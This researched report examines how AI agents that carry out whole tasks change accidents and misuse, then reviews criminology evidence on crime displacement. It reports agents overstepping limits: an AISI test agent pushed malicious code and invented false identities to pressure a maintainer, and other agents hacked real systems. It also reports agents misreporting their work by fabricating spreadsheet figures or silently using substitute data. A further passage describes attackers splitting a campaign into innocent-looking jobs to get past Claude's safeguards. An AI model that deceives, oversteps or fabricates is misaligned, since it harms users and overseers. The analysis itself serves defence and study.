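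In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project. It created false identities to press the project's maintainer to accept the code, but the maintainer refused. The maintainer's review had most of the features that make a check effective. The maintainer did not work for AISI or share the agent's goal, could read the proposed code, and had the authority to reject it. AISI nevertheless concluded that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on human vigilance.

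AISI's own checks were weaker. It had deliberately given the agents open internet access after judging the risk acceptable with earlier models, and did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as models improved. The unsanctioned behaviour began on 25 July. General security monitoring detected unusual traffic on 28 July, and staff ended all the runs within an hour of the alert. AISI had no monitoring designed to watch the test while it ran, and such monitoring could have raised the alarm sooner.

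The task may have encouraged the behaviour. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to conclude that it could succeed only by going beyond the intended task. But agents also overstepped in some runs with adequate instructions, so fixing the mistake would not have prevented every case. AISI had not told the agents to avoid deceiving people, because that had not previously seemed necessary.

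According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), Anthropic and Meta also disclosed that their models had hacked real systems during testing.

### The errors that agents remove

Having one agent carry out every step can also prevent some accidents. In the three-person office, a clerk may mistype an account number or forget to tell the manager that a supplier has already sent a corrected invoice. An agent that carries the figures from the invoice to the payment has fewer chances to make either mistake. The I-PASS study suggested that poor handovers can cause many errors or let them go unnoticed.

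A gap reduces errors only if it catches more than it adds. Suppose 20 of 1,000 payments are wrong when they reach a clerk, and she catches 30 percent of those errors, or six. If she also mistypes seven figures, the company would have fewer errors without her step. Now suppose an agent does the earlier steps more accurately and only five payments arrive wrong. The clerk will catch one or two and still mistype seven. The case for routine handovers therefore gets weaker as agents improve. But this calculation counts every error equally, and a mistyped reference number does much less harm than a deleted database, so the case for a gap before a drastic, irreversible step can remain strong even when errors are rare.

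Few studies have measured the errors that agents remove. Wang, Shao and colleagues (2025), in *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?*, note that a program can process 10,000 data entries with fewer errors than someone editing them by hand, but they don't say how many fewer. The paper mainly compares how people and agents work. The researchers hired 48 freelancers to do 16 tasks, such as analysing data and designing a web page, and gave the same tasks to four agent systems. Each task had a program that checked the result at several stages.

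People and agents went through largely the same steps in nearly the same order. On tasks that both completed successfully, agents took 88.3 percent less time. Freelancers charged an average of $24.79 per task, compared with $0.94 and $2.39 for the two agents whose costs the researchers could estimate. But the agents' success rates were 32.5 to 49.5 percent lower. These agents date from 2025, and newer models would probably narrow the gap in success rates.

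How the agents failed matters more here than how often they failed. In one task, agents had to copy figures from scanned bills into a spreadsheet. One agent could not read the bills, so it entered plausible numbers it had invented and did not say so. When a clerk hands over a form with blank boxes, the next person can see that something is missing. This spreadsheet looked complete, so the only way to find the error was to go back to the bills.

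Another agent struggled to extract numbers from company reports that a user had supplied, so it searched the web for reports and worked from different files. Wang and colleagues call this misuse of a tool, because the search hid the agent's inability to read the originals. The reports were public, so the substitution might have done no harm, but with private company records the agent could easily have used the wrong data.

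People also paused on their own to reread the instructions, often partway through a long task, which agents seldom did. People may do this only because their memory is poorer, but the researchers suggest that rereading could also prevent false assumptions about the next step. Some agents did check that a file existed or inspect its contents, and one system, Manus, asked its user for confirmation more often than the others. Designers can therefore build agents that pause and ask.

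People may spend some of the time they save on checking the AI's work. Freelancers who used AI for a single step worked 24.3 percent faster than those who did not use it. Those who handed AI the whole task worked 17.7 percent slower, partly because they had to verify and correct the result. The comparison was not randomised, and the researchers suspect that less skilled workers were more likely to hand over the whole task.

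### What incident records cannot show

Incident records show that a type of accident can happen, and sometimes how, but not how often it happens per task. *Agent-Inflicted Damage*, by the data security vendor Cyera, counts 188 cases in which agents caused damage without any attacker. Calculating a rate would also require the number of tasks that ended without damage, which usually only the companies that hold the logs could count.

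The cases that become public are not typical either. A founder who loses a database may post about it, while a developer who restores a file has little reason to. *Deviant Machines* (Lemieux and Abouzeid, 2026), which examines the July incidents using theories from criminology, warns that disclosure determines which cases enter the record, so the record cannot be used to estimate how often such behaviour occurs.

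Even a published entry can be wrong. OECD's *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025), an entry in a public incident monitor with AI-generated text, refers to permanent data loss, although Lemkin recovered his data. Measuring accident severity from such entries would overstate it.

AISI does report the number of runs, and 10 in 122 is about 8 percent. But AISI had opened internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyberattacks, and most of the 19 actions came from one sustained effort by a single agent. AISI says it cannot yet tell how likely such behaviour is in other settings. The setting can matter a great deal. When OpenAI repeated ExploitGym tests with the software and instructions that surround its public ChatGPT product, the models' tendency to break into infrastructure fell more than 100-fold in some cases.

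We also can't tell from the records whether a human team would have done better. Knight's technician made an error that cost far more than either deleted database. The comparison also depends on what would have happened without the agent. Lemkin was working without a developer, so he might otherwise have hired one or not built the app at all. At PocketOS, an employee using Railway's website would have had 48 hours to reverse the deletion, but one using the same token as the agent would not.

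A fair test would give people and agents the same tasks and the same permissions, including the power to do serious damage. Wang and colleagues came closest, but they observed only 64 agent attempts, in a protected environment. If an agent caused a serious accident once in 1,000 tasks, 64 attempts would have about a 6 percent chance of including even one.

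## What happens to misuse when one agent carries out every step?

Agents make complex computer crime possible for people who lack the skill, time or accomplices for it. One person can now attempt intrusions that previously took a team, and can finish some of them overnight. But people still choose the victims and collect the money. Many of the old obstacles also remain for crimes that need materials and laboratory work.

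### A crime as a sequence of steps

In 1994 the criminologist Derek Cornish suggested writing out each type of crime as a script, a step-by-step account from preparation to getaway that lists the people, tools and places each step needs. Police who write out the script for car theft will notice that the thief has to find a car nobody is watching, and later a buyer who asks no questions. If they think of the theft as a single act, they may consider only better locks.

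An accounts clerk who wants to pay a fake supplier also has a script to follow. She must set up a company and a bank account, get the records clerk to add the supplier, submit an invoice, get the manager to approve it, and move the money before anyone looks for it. Each step takes time or nerve, and two of them require her to deceive or recruit a colleague.

Computer security has its own version, the kill chain, which researchers at the defence company Lockheed Martin published in 2011. It divides an intrusion into seven stages, from studying the target to stealing or destroying its data. The intruder has to complete every stage, so a defender can stop the attack by blocking any one of them. Real intruders skip and repeat stages, but the idea explains why crimes with many steps are hard. The chances of success at each stage multiply, as they do in a chain of office tasks, so an intruder with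 an 80 percent chance at each of seven stages succeeds about 21 percent of the time, while one with a 95 percent chance at each succeeds about 70 percent of the time.

An agent can raise the chance of success at each stage by supplying skills that the offender lacks. It also reduces the time and effort lost when an attempt fails. Suppose one in ten intrusion attempts succeeds. A team that needs two weeks per attempt can make 26 attempts a year, and may well give up before the first success. Someone whose agents attack 30 targets in parallel has a 96 percent chance of getting into at least one, if the attempts are independent.

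Agents also replace accomplices, who can refuse, demand a share or talk to the police. They are imperfect replacements because developers train most commercial models to refuse criminal requests, and a developer that keeps records of conversations may discover the crime in them. An offender can avoid that supervision by running an open-weight model, whose files anyone can download.

### The espionage campaign of 2025

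Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes the best-known case. In mid-September 2025, the company detected a group using its coding agent, Claude Code, against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic believes the Chinese state sponsored the group, and confirmed a handful of successful break-ins.

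A person first entered a target. Software the group had written then divided the attack into small jobs, gave them to many copies of the agent, and combined the results. Anthropic estimates that the agents did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work. In one example, the agent spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a weakness, and a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the findings and approving the next stage. In another, the agent spent two to six hours extracting and sorting a database, and the person spent five to twenty minutes. In a shorter account, Anthropic wrote that people made perhaps four to six critical decisions per hacking campaign.

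People made those decisions when the attack was about to escalate, choosing whether to move from scouting to breaking in, whether to use stolen passwords, and which data to take. The attackers had, in effect, kept approval prompts in their own workflow. They needed them because the agent often overstated its findings and sometimes made things up. It reported passwords that did not work and presented public information as a discovery. A criminal who relies on an agent therefore has to spend time checking its work.

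An agent's share of the work may overstate what it can do, because a person who does only a tenth of the work may be doing the part the agent cannot. The Council on Foreign Relations stresses that the attack was not entirely autonomous, because the hackers monitored the agents, reviewed their work for accuracy and redirected them.

Outside experts also doubted the report itself, as PC Gamer's *Anthropic reports the first 80-90% 'AI-orchestrated' cyber espionage campaign* noted in its headline. Anthropic published no network addresses, malware samples or similar traces that other defenders could use to check its account. It also sells the model, so it has a commercial interest in readers believing the model is highly capable. But a company gains little from announcing that spies used its product successfully, and later cases make the general account more believable.

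### From a state to individuals

By September 2026, a similar way of working had spread to attackers without state backing. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, with technical traces for several. It reports that attackers in every class the company investigated used this approach, partly because anyone can now download software that coordinates the agents.

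A single French-speaking activist targeted 42 organisations, mostly connected with European politics, and broke into at least 14. The activist also built a website where people could look up supporters of a political movement by name. In another case, criminals whom Anthropic links to the extortion group ShinyHunters broke into a software company and stole data belonging to about 200 of its customers. Agents did nearly all the work.

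People still chose the targets, reviewed the results and decided how to make money from them. Anthropic argues that autonomy reduces the cost of an attack while leaving the likely payoff about the same, so attacking some victims becomes worthwhile when it wasn't before. Suppose an attack on a small firm has a 10 percent chance of yielding 5,000 dollars. The average return is 500 dollars, which is far less than the cost of two weeks of a skilled team's time but enough to cover a few hundred dollars of computing. Attacks on small firms could therefore increase even if nobody becomes more dishonest and no single attack becomes more damaging.

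Anthropic warns that these cases are not typical of misuse, because it chose the most notable and novel ones. Like the accident records, they cannot show how common such attacks are. In several of the most serious break-ins, a person directed every step. Autonomy clearly helps an attacker reach more victims, but these cases are weaker evidence that it makes each attack worse.

### Less time to notice

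A slow attack gives the victim time to notice it, and AI agents can take away much of that time. Unit 42, the incident response team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, investigated a ransomware attack, in which criminals demand payment for leaving a company's systems or data alone. Its paper *An AI-Assisted Cyber Attack* describes how the attacker's agents worked through the company's network in less than ten hours. If they had started at eight in the evening, they could have finished before the day staff arrived to read the overnight alerts.

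Unit 42 says the same work would normally take human teams about two weeks. That makes the agents more than 30 times faster in calendar time, but only about eight times faster in working hours if the human teams worked ten eight-hour days. The two-week figure is an estimate, since no human team carried out the same attack. Unit 42 also sells protection against such attacks. The attacker said during negotiations that they had used leading AI models, and the investigators found files and activity patterns consistent with that.

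One obstacle, branch protection, did stop the attacker from hiding a way back in by changing files that configure the company's cloud systems. Branch protection is a set of rules that blocks changes to the main copy of a program's code unless they meet certain conditions, such as another person's approval. Trying a hundred variations a minute doesn't help an agent if the next step needs a permission it cannot obtain. The rule did not save the company, because the attacker had other ways to keep access, but it shows that a check enforced by software can work against a fast attacker.

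### What 832 banned accounts show

Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) analyses 832 accounts that the company banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. It compares their behaviour with MITRE ATT&CK, a widely used catalogue of attackers' techniques.

Most of these people used AI for part of an attack. Two thirds used it for preparation, such as writing malware, and only 6.5 percent used it to move deeper into a network after breaking in. But the share of accounts that Anthropic rated as medium risk or higher rose from 33 percent in the first six months to 56 percent in the second. Attackers also shifted from using AI to get into systems to using it inside them, for work that used to require more technical knowledge.

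The rise in risk is hard to interpret. Anthropic used its own scoring system and included only accounts with enough detail to assess, which may over-represent the more ambitious offenders. The share of high-risk accounts can also rise without any increase in the number of dangerous people, for instance if Anthropic became better at turning away petty offenders before they left much of a record.

The analysis suggests that skill has become a poor guide to what an attacker can do. The least skilled people in the data used about 16 techniques on average, and the most skilled used about 20. Anthropic found that the most lasting sign of a high-risk attacker was software that let the model link separate stages of an attack with little human input.

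That conclusion may be partly circular. The 2025 espionage campaign used about the same number of techniques as many medium-risk attackers and broke into only a handful of targets, but it received the maximum risk score of 100. If the scoring system counts autonomy as a danger in itself, it will rate autonomous attackers as more dangerous. The scores therefore reflect what an attacker might be able to do more than how much harm victims suffered.

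### Simulated attacks with many linked steps

Test results don't depend on which crimes are discovered, because researchers set the task and count every attempt. AISI, whose agents attacked real projects during a test in July 2026, also builds cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for practising attacks. In one range, taking over a company's network requires 32 linked steps. AISI first estimated that a human expert would need 14 hours to complete them, and later raised the estimate to about 20.

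*Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* reports results on this range for models released between August 2024 and February 2026. AISI later tested Anthropic's Mythos Preview on the same range and on a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. The latest results are in AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range* (2026). Zero Energy has stronger defences, and its designers did not deliberately leave a way in.

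| Simulated network | Model | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Company network, 32 steps | GPT-4o (August 2024) | 1.7 steps on average |
| Company network, 32 steps | Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 9.8 steps on average |
| Company network, 32 steps | Mythos Preview (later version) | All steps in 6 of 10 attempts |
| Industrial control system, 7 steps | Mythos Preview (later version) | All steps in 3 of 10 attempts |
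| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | No successful attempts |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed runs |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 runs |

A small improvement in reliability at each step can take an agent from completing about ten steps of an attack to usually completing all 32. Suppose that every step is equally hard and that a single failure ends the attempt. An agent that succeeds at each step 91 percent of the time will complete about ten steps on average and finish the whole attack only one time in twenty. At 98.4 percent, it will finish six times in ten. These figures are rough, because real steps differ in difficulty and the models in the table had different computing budgets, but they show why a long sequence of steps can protect a company well for years and then stop doing so within a few months.

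Completing Zero Energy was also cheap. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about 50 dollars, on a network that AISI had spent five months building. The median run took 15.4 hours and cost 168 dollars. An attacker would have other expenses and would risk prison, but the cost of computing would rarely stop an attack at that price.

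The same models might not get into a real company as reliably. Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, lists several reasons. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards. The network ran automatic protection against malware, but no person or AI responded to alerts, so nobody interrupted the attack during those 15 hours. A mistake in the network's router also let the agents skip part of the script by reaching protected systems without first breaking into the computers in front of them. The goal was narrow and the network was small, with none of the cloud services that most organisations use. However, AISI noted that a larger budget or a human guide could improve the results.

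Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* also tests whether a model can carry out an entire attack and recover from failures along the way. GPT-6 Astra's average success rate was 59 percent, compared with 27 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. In a separate test of finding unknown flaws in real software and hardware, neither model solved any challenge in the hardest category. OpenAI reserves its "Critical" rating for models that can, for example, plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a general goal. Constantin reports that AISI considers its own results for both Astra models consistent with that rating.

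### How gaps can protect the offender

Dividing work between people makes some crimes harder, but it can also prevent anyone from recognising a crime. In the invented-supplier fraud, the official who registers the company sees an ordinary registration. The bank sees a new business customer, and the manager sees an invoice from a supplier already in the database. Each could stop the fraud but has little reason to.

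Governments have used the same arrangement to develop weapons. Anthropic's September report describes Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons programme, which employed thousands of researchers. Most believed they were doing basic or defensive research, because their superiors had not told them the programme's purpose. Some learned it only after promotion into an inner circle. Any of the researchers might have objected or leaked the secret if they had known it.

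The attackers in the 2025 campaign used software that gave the agent, Claude, one small technical job at a time, each of which looked legitimate on its own. They also claimed to work for security firms testing their clients' defences, a real job that involves many of the same tasks. Claude was trained to avoid taking part in attacks, but it lacked the information to recognise this one. A more cautious model would not entirely solve the problem, because it would also refuse honest security testers who send identical requests.

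Misuse is not necessarily worse when one agent does all the work than when several people share it. If an offender gives an agent the whole plan in one conversation, the model or a monitoring system can examine all of it at once, which no clerk in a payments office could do. This makes the crime easier to recognise, although using one agent also makes it easier to carry out. The offender can avoid recognition by splitting the work again, but then a person or a piece of software has to keep track of the pieces.

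Developers can respond by examining several requests together. Anthropic detected the 2025 campaign from its sustained pattern of activity, but only after the attackers had broken into some targets. OpenAI says that its safeguards have become better at using context from several conversations, and that its monitoring takes in more context for high-risk users. A developer can connect the requests this way only if it keeps the conversations and the offender does not divide the work among several companies' models. Some customers pay for a service that stores nothing, usually for legitimate reasons of confidentiality, so closer monitoring also reduces privacy for people who have done nothing wrong.

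### Crimes with physical steps

An intrusion can happen entirely on computers, so an agent can attempt every technical step. Many other crimes include steps that software cannot carry out. A burglar has to enter the building, for example, and a smuggler has to get the goods across a border.

Biological misuse is the most serious case. Someone who wanted to cause an outbreak would need suitable materials and equipment, and the practical skill to handle living organisms without ruining the work or infecting themselves. Reading about a laboratory technique is a poor substitute for practising it, since many failures come from small handling errors that a beginner does not recognise. Companies that make DNA to order commonly check the requested sequence and the customer before accepting an order, though not all do. Such a check is a gap in the full sense, because another person or program, with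 its own information, can refuse to continue.

These steps limit how much an agent can speed up the whole project. If planning and paperwork take two months of a two-year project, an agent that did them instantly would shorten it by only about 8 percent. The saving would be larger if the agent's advice also prevented failed experiments, and researchers have tried to measure that effect directly.

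*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports a randomised trial with 153 people who had little laboratory experience. One group could use the internet, and the other could also use AI models from mid-2025. Both attempted a series of safe laboratory tasks that together resembled work with viruses. In the AI group, 5.2 percent completed the core sequence, compared with 6.6 percent in the internet group, which is not a meaningful difference. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks, but none of those differences was statistically significant. Combining the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from a moderate reduction to more than a doubling.

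Novices gained far more when the work stayed on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), novices with AI models were about four times as accurate as those with only the internet. They also did better than experts who had only the internet on three of the four question sets with an expert comparison. The two trials used different tasks and participants, so the contrast is not exact, but it is consistent with AI removing much of the knowledge barrier and leaving much of the practical one.

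Neither trial settles what current agents could do for a novice. The laboratory trial ended in August 2025, and models have improved greatly since. Its participants also had only weeks, while a determined offender might practise for years. Few people in either group finished the whole sequence, so the trial could easily have missed a modest effect on completion, the outcome that matters most.

Trained scientists, by contrast, already have the laboratory and the skill. In its September report, Anthropic describes five cases of research that could support the development of both biological weapons and medicines. All the people involved were working scientists, and Anthropic does not claim that they intended harm. One used Claude to draft a complete grant application for virus research in about an hour. Another spent weeks planning bird flu experiments but had to use Anthropic's weaker models,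 which gave mostly clerical help, because the company's filters blocked such work on its stronger ones.

Anthropic does not see these cases as evidence that Claude's help poses an imminent biological threat. It designed its filters mainly to keep novices away from known weapons, and they blocked little of the work in two of the projects, on venoms and toxins. The company concluded that a filter cannot reliably infer a specialist's intentions from technical requests, because a drug developer and a weapons developer may ask for the same thing. It now favours offering its most advanced biological capabilities only to users it has vetted.

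## When crime is made harder, does it fall, or does it move?

When someone makes a crime harder to commit, that crime usually falls. Some offenders switch to another target, place or method, but in most evaluations this cancels only part of the reduction. The main exceptions are measures that left an equally good alternative readily available. Nearly all of this evidence concerns ordinary crime, such as car theft and burglary, where researchers have measured the effect of obstacles for four decades.

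### Changing the setting

From the 1970s onwards, the British criminologist Ronald Clarke and his colleagues at the Home Office developed situational crime prevention, which changes the setting instead of the offender. They assumed that offenders make choices, though often within seconds and with poor information. A thief looking at a parked car considers how hard it will be to start, who might be watching and what the car is worth. The owner can influence all three without knowing anything about the thief.

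In 2003 Clarke and Derek Cornish, who also devised crime scripts, listed 25 techniques under five headings.

| Heading | Example from public places | Example from a payments office |
|---|---|---|
| Increase the effort | Steering locks on cars | Telephone a new supplier before adding it |
| Increase the risks | Cameras in a car park | Recheck a random sample of paid invoices |
| Reduce the rewards | Empty shop tills overnight | Cap the first payment to any new supplier |
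| Reduce provocations | Keep rival football fans apart | Settle staff complaints about pay quickly |
| Remove excuses | Post clear rules at the entrance | Have staff declare any interest in a supplier |

Friction works mainly by increasing effort. It can also remove an excuse, because a clerk who has to justify a payment in writing can't easily claim later that she never thought about it.

Many criminologists doubted that making crime harder would reduce it overall. Most theories in the 1980s treated crime as the product of deep psychological or social problems, which implied that a thief stopped by a better lock would find another outlet. Mayhew, Clarke and Elliott (1989), in *Motorcycle Theft, Helmet Legislation and Displacement*, argued more narrowly that an offender will switch only if another crime serves the same purpose without much more effort or risk. For example, a broker who can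 no longer profit from insider trading is unlikely to take up mugging, but he might try another kind of fraud or stop offending.

The criminologist Nick Tilley offers a thought experiment on the same point. If everybody removed their locks tomorrow, crime would surely rise, so locks must be preventing some crime now. This is a good argument that not all blocked crime moves, but we need data to estimate how much of it does.

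### Where blocked crime can go

Suppose the payments office starts to telephone every new supplier, and a dishonest accounts clerk can no longer pay her invented company. If she commits a different crime instead, criminologists call it displacement. They usually distinguish five types:

- **Place:** she transfers to a branch that does not make the calls.
- **Time:** she waits until August, when the records clerk is away and nobody telephones.
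- **Target:** she sends her false invoices to another company.
- **Method:** she changes the bank details of a supplier already in the database. Researchers also call this tactical displacement.
- **Offence:** she gives up on invoices and inflates her expenses.

Some researchers add a sixth type, in which someone else takes an opportunity that one offender has given up. This is common in drug markets, where a new dealer may replace one the police have arrested.

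Displacement can still leave the victim better off. If an employee who can no longer invent suppliers inflates expenses instead, the company would probably lose less money. Displacement can also make things worse, for example if car thieves who can no longer start an empty car begin threatening drivers for their keys.

The clerk may instead learn to get around the telephone call, perhaps by giving the number of a friend who pretends to be the supplier. This is adaptation, because she eventually commits the same crime against the same company. Adaptation is not sharply distinct from a change of method, but it tends to take time, and a study that ends after a year can easily miss it.

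Crime can also fall in places the measure didn't cover. Clarke and Weisburd (1994) named this effect in *Diffusion of Crime Control Benefits*. One of the two causes they describe is deterrence, in which offenders overestimate their risk of being caught. A bus company in the north of England put working cameras on two of its 80 double-deck buses and dummy cameras on three more. Vandalism fell sharply across the whole fleet. The company had caught some children on film and taken one of the camera buses to local schools, and the children didn't know how many other buses had cameras.

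The other is discouragement, which happens when a crime no longer seems worth the trouble, even if the risk has not changed. On one British housing estate, burglars often broke in to steal the cash from coin-fed gas and electricity meters. The authorities replaced the meters only in homes that had already been burgled, as part of a wider package of measures, but burglary fell throughout the estate. Burglars could no longer count on finding a meter full of cash in any given home.

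Through diffusion, a partial check can also reduce crime it doesn't cover. At an electronics warehouse in New Jersey, security staff began counting the camcorders and video recorders every day. Thefts of those items fell, as did thefts of radar detectors and portable CD players, which nobody was counting. Other staff apparently didn't know which goods were being counted.

Clarke and Weisburd did not search systematically for such cases. Earlier researchers had mostly noticed them by accident, so the examples show that diffusion happens but not how common it is. This kind of deterrence also depends on offenders not knowing what a measure covers. If the warehouse staff had seen the list, they could have gone back to stealing CD players.

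### Motorcycles without helmets

West Germany reduced motorcycle theft through a law meant to prevent head injuries. The law required helmets on faster motorcycles from 1976 and on slower ones from 1978, but at first set no penalty for riding without one. In August 1980 the police began issuing on-the-spot fines. From then on, anyone who stole a motorcycle on impulse would quickly attract attention unless he had a helmet with him.

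The unenforced law had no visible effect on theft. Once the fines began, thefts fell from about 150,000 in 1980 to about 50,000 in 1986. The fall was gradual, probably because enforcement became stricter and more people learned about the rule.

Before looking for displaced thefts, Mayhew and colleagues considered which thieves were most likely to switch to other vehicles. A professional who wants to sell a motorcycle will buy a helmet, but a joyrider or someone who has missed the last bus home might take a car or a bicycle instead. Car thefts rose by only about 6,000, roughly the same increase as in the seven years before the fines. Even if all of these were displaced motorcycle thefts, they would make up for only 6 percent of the 100,000 that disappeared.

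Bicycle thefts rose in 1981 and 1982 but were more than 50,000 below their 1980 level by the end of the period. That figure is less reliable, because household insurance stopped covering bicycles around 1983, which gave owners less reason to report thefts.

All other thefts combined rose from 1.86 million to 2.26 million over the same years. Mayhew and colleagues reasonably cite this increase to show that German crime was not simply falling. But an increase of 400,000 could also include many thefts by former motorcycle thieves. This seems unlikely, since they would have had to switch to crimes quite unlike taking a motorcycle to get home, though the statistics can't rule it out.

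Motorcycle thefts also fell in London, by 24 percent in the year after a helmet law took effect there in 1973, and a Dutch survey found a similar drop after the Netherlands introduced its law in 1975. The fall in Germany is therefore unlikely to be a quirk of German records.

### Cars with and without protection

Car theft gives more evidence of displacement, because an old car is a good substitute for a new one. In the early 1970s, Britain required steering locks on new cars only. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Step 49*, part of an American guide for crime analysts, reports that new cars' share of thefts fell from 20.9 percent in 1969 to 5.1 percent in 1973. The overall theft rate hardly changed, because thieves took older cars instead. *Step 49* describes this as one of the few documented cases in which displacement wiped out most of the gains, at least in the short run. Car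 theft fell in West Germany, which had earlier required the locks on old cars too, leaving thieves without an easy alternative.

The best estimate of the net effect comes from a later device, the electronic immobiliser, which prevents the engine from starting without the right key, even if a thief joins the wires under the dashboard. The European Union required one in every new car from October 1998. *The Engine Immobilizer* (van Ours and Vollaard, 2013) compares cars built before and after the device became standard, using Dutch records for 24 car models between 1995 and 2008.

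This comparison is more convincing than most because the year of manufacture largely decided which cars had the device. When owners decide for themselves, careful ones tend to buy more security and also to park in safer places, so a simple comparison of protected and unprotected cars would exaggerate the device's effect.

The immobiliser reduced the risk of theft by 72 percent for cars that had one. The risk for older cars without one rose by 26 percent, though this estimate is imprecise. Van Ours and Vollaard subtracted the increase from the reduction to get a net reduction of 46 percent. In the published version, *The engine immobiliser* (2016), they put it at 40 percent. They also calculated that preventing one theft required fitting 34 cars with a 50-euro device, at a total cost of 1,700 euros.

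Thieves could easily pick out cars that were likely to lack an immobiliser. Dutch number plates show roughly when a car was registered, and some older models never had one as standard. The Peugeot 205, which went out of production in 1998, was recognisable from across the street. Motorcycle theft did not rise. The displacement was also partly temporary, because the supply of easy targets shrank as owners scrapped their old cars.

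If offenders can't tell protected targets from unprotected ones, a measure is more likely to reduce crime against both than to move it from one to the other. For example, obscene and annoying calls fell by about 20 percent in parts of New Jersey after the telephone company introduced Caller ID, which displays the number of an incoming call. Only 1 or 2 percent of customers had the device, but callers had no way to know which ones. By contrast, a sticker advertising a car's hidden tracking device lets thieves see which car is protected, so it may protect that car at the expense of the one parked next to it.

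Home burglary may fall between these cases. The Netherlands has required burglary-proof doors and windows in new homes since 1999. Van Ours and Vollaard found in *Does Regulation of Built-in Security Reduce Crime?* that the rule reduced the annual risk of burglary in those homes from 1.1 to 0.8 percent. Burglars also seemed to avoid older houses beside the new ones, but it was unclear whether they broke into older houses elsewhere more often.

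### A parallel from suicide prevention

Governments have often restricted access to a common means of suicide, and researchers have then examined whether deaths by other means rose. This research is relevant to whether strongly motivated people will always find another way, though the comparison with crime is limited because a person in crisis is not an offender and is not calculating a profit.

Making one method of harm more difficult often does not push people to another. *Association Between Means Restriction of Poison and Method-Specific Suicide Rates* (Lim, Buckley and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 62 studies of national restrictions on poisons in 26 countries. Suicides by the restricted means generally fell without an equivalent rise in suicides by other means. The researchers note that many attempts are impulsive, and that an obstacle or delay gives the person a better chance of surviving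 the crisis.

Researchers can measure displacement more directly with safety barriers on bridges, because they can count deaths at nearby sites. Pirkis and colleagues pooled nine studies and found that barriers reduced deaths at the protected sites by 86 percent. Deaths at nearby sites rose by 44 percent, but the total across all sites fell by 28 percent.

These percentages have different baselines, so we can't subtract one from the other. Suppose the protected sites had 100 deaths over some period and the nearby sites had 80. Deaths would fall to 14 at the protected sites and rise to about 115 at the nearby ones, and the total would fall from 180 to 129. The increase at the nearby sites would offset about two fifths of the reduction at the protected sites.

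The 44 percent figure is probably too high. *Effectiveness of physical barriers to prevent suicide by jumping from high-risk bridges*, a later review, points out that most of the studies involved small numbers, and that the data were almost as compatible with a decrease in suicides at nearby sites as with an increase. One of the larger studies had found a 63 percent increase at nearby bridges in the first years after a barrier went up. When the same researchers looked again later, they found a long-term decrease of 20 percent, and thought unfortunate media coverage had probably caused the early rise.

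*Cost-effectiveness of Installing Barriers at Bridge and Cliff Sites for Suicide Prevention* (2022) pooled more studies and estimated an 84 percent reduction in suicides at protected bridges. It found almost no change nearby on average, with a plausible range from a 15 percent fall to a 20 percent rise. The total benefit is therefore probably larger than the older estimate of 28 percent.

Counting deaths across a wider area can also reveal displacement to places farther away. Before Melbourne's West Gate Bridge had a barrier, about 40 percent of suicides by jumping in the state of Victoria happened there. Dwyer, Spittal and colleagues (2023), in *Structural intervention at one bridge decreases the overall jumping suicide rate*, found that the statewide rate fell after the barrier went up.

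The national evidence is less consistent. When England and Wales replaced a toxic form of household gas in the 1960s, their total suicide rate fell by a third. The Netherlands made the same change, but its total rate rose by 31 percent over about a decade. *Effectiveness of suicide means restriction* (Steeg, Ledden and colleagues, 2025) reports that deaths by other means rose after such changes in eight of the 13 countries with usable figures. Lim and colleagues attribute these rises to longer historical trends. They may be right, but comparing national rates over ten years is a poor way to separate a general trend from substitution. Steeg and colleagues also rated 12 of the 20 reviews in their overview as critically low in quality, and found that the reviews of barriers relied repeatedly on the same few sites.

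### What 102 evaluations found

Individual cases can support almost any view of displacement, so it matters how often each result occurs. Guerette and Bowers (2009), in *Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits*, began with more than 200 evaluations of situational measures, of which 102 had looked for displacement or diffusion or had published data that made it possible to look. These contained 574 observations, each a check for one kind of movement. One evaluation could contribute several, for instance by checking two neighbouring districts and a different offence.

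Guerette and Bowers found signs of displacement in 26 percent of the observations and signs of diffusion in 27 percent. The rest, nearly half, showed neither. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *The Evidence on Displacement* gives a breakdown that covers 572 of the observations:

| Type of movement | Observations | Displacement | Diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place | 272 | 23% | 37% |
| Offence | 140 | 26% | 16% |
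| Target | 80 | 33% | 24% |
| Method | 49 | 22% | 12% |
| Time | 31 | 36% | 16% |
| All types | 572 | 26% | 27% |

Displacement and diffusion nearly tie in the bottom row because of the observations about place, which make up almost half of the total and are the only type where diffusion was more common. In the other 300 observations, displacement appeared 28 percent of the time and diffusion 17 percent. The summary criminologists often give, that diffusion is about as likely as displacement, therefore fits a street patrol or a neighbourhood scheme better than a measure against fraud, where distance may hardly matter.

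These percentages count results without measuring their size. A measure that prevented 500 burglaries and moved five would count as displacement, just like one that moved all 500. The two reviewers who read each evaluation recorded only whether the evidence was consistent with displacement. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Appendix A* warns that many of the evaluations had designs too weak for a confident answer. Researchers may also have looked for displacement in time mainly where they already suspected it, which could explain the high rate among only 31 observations.

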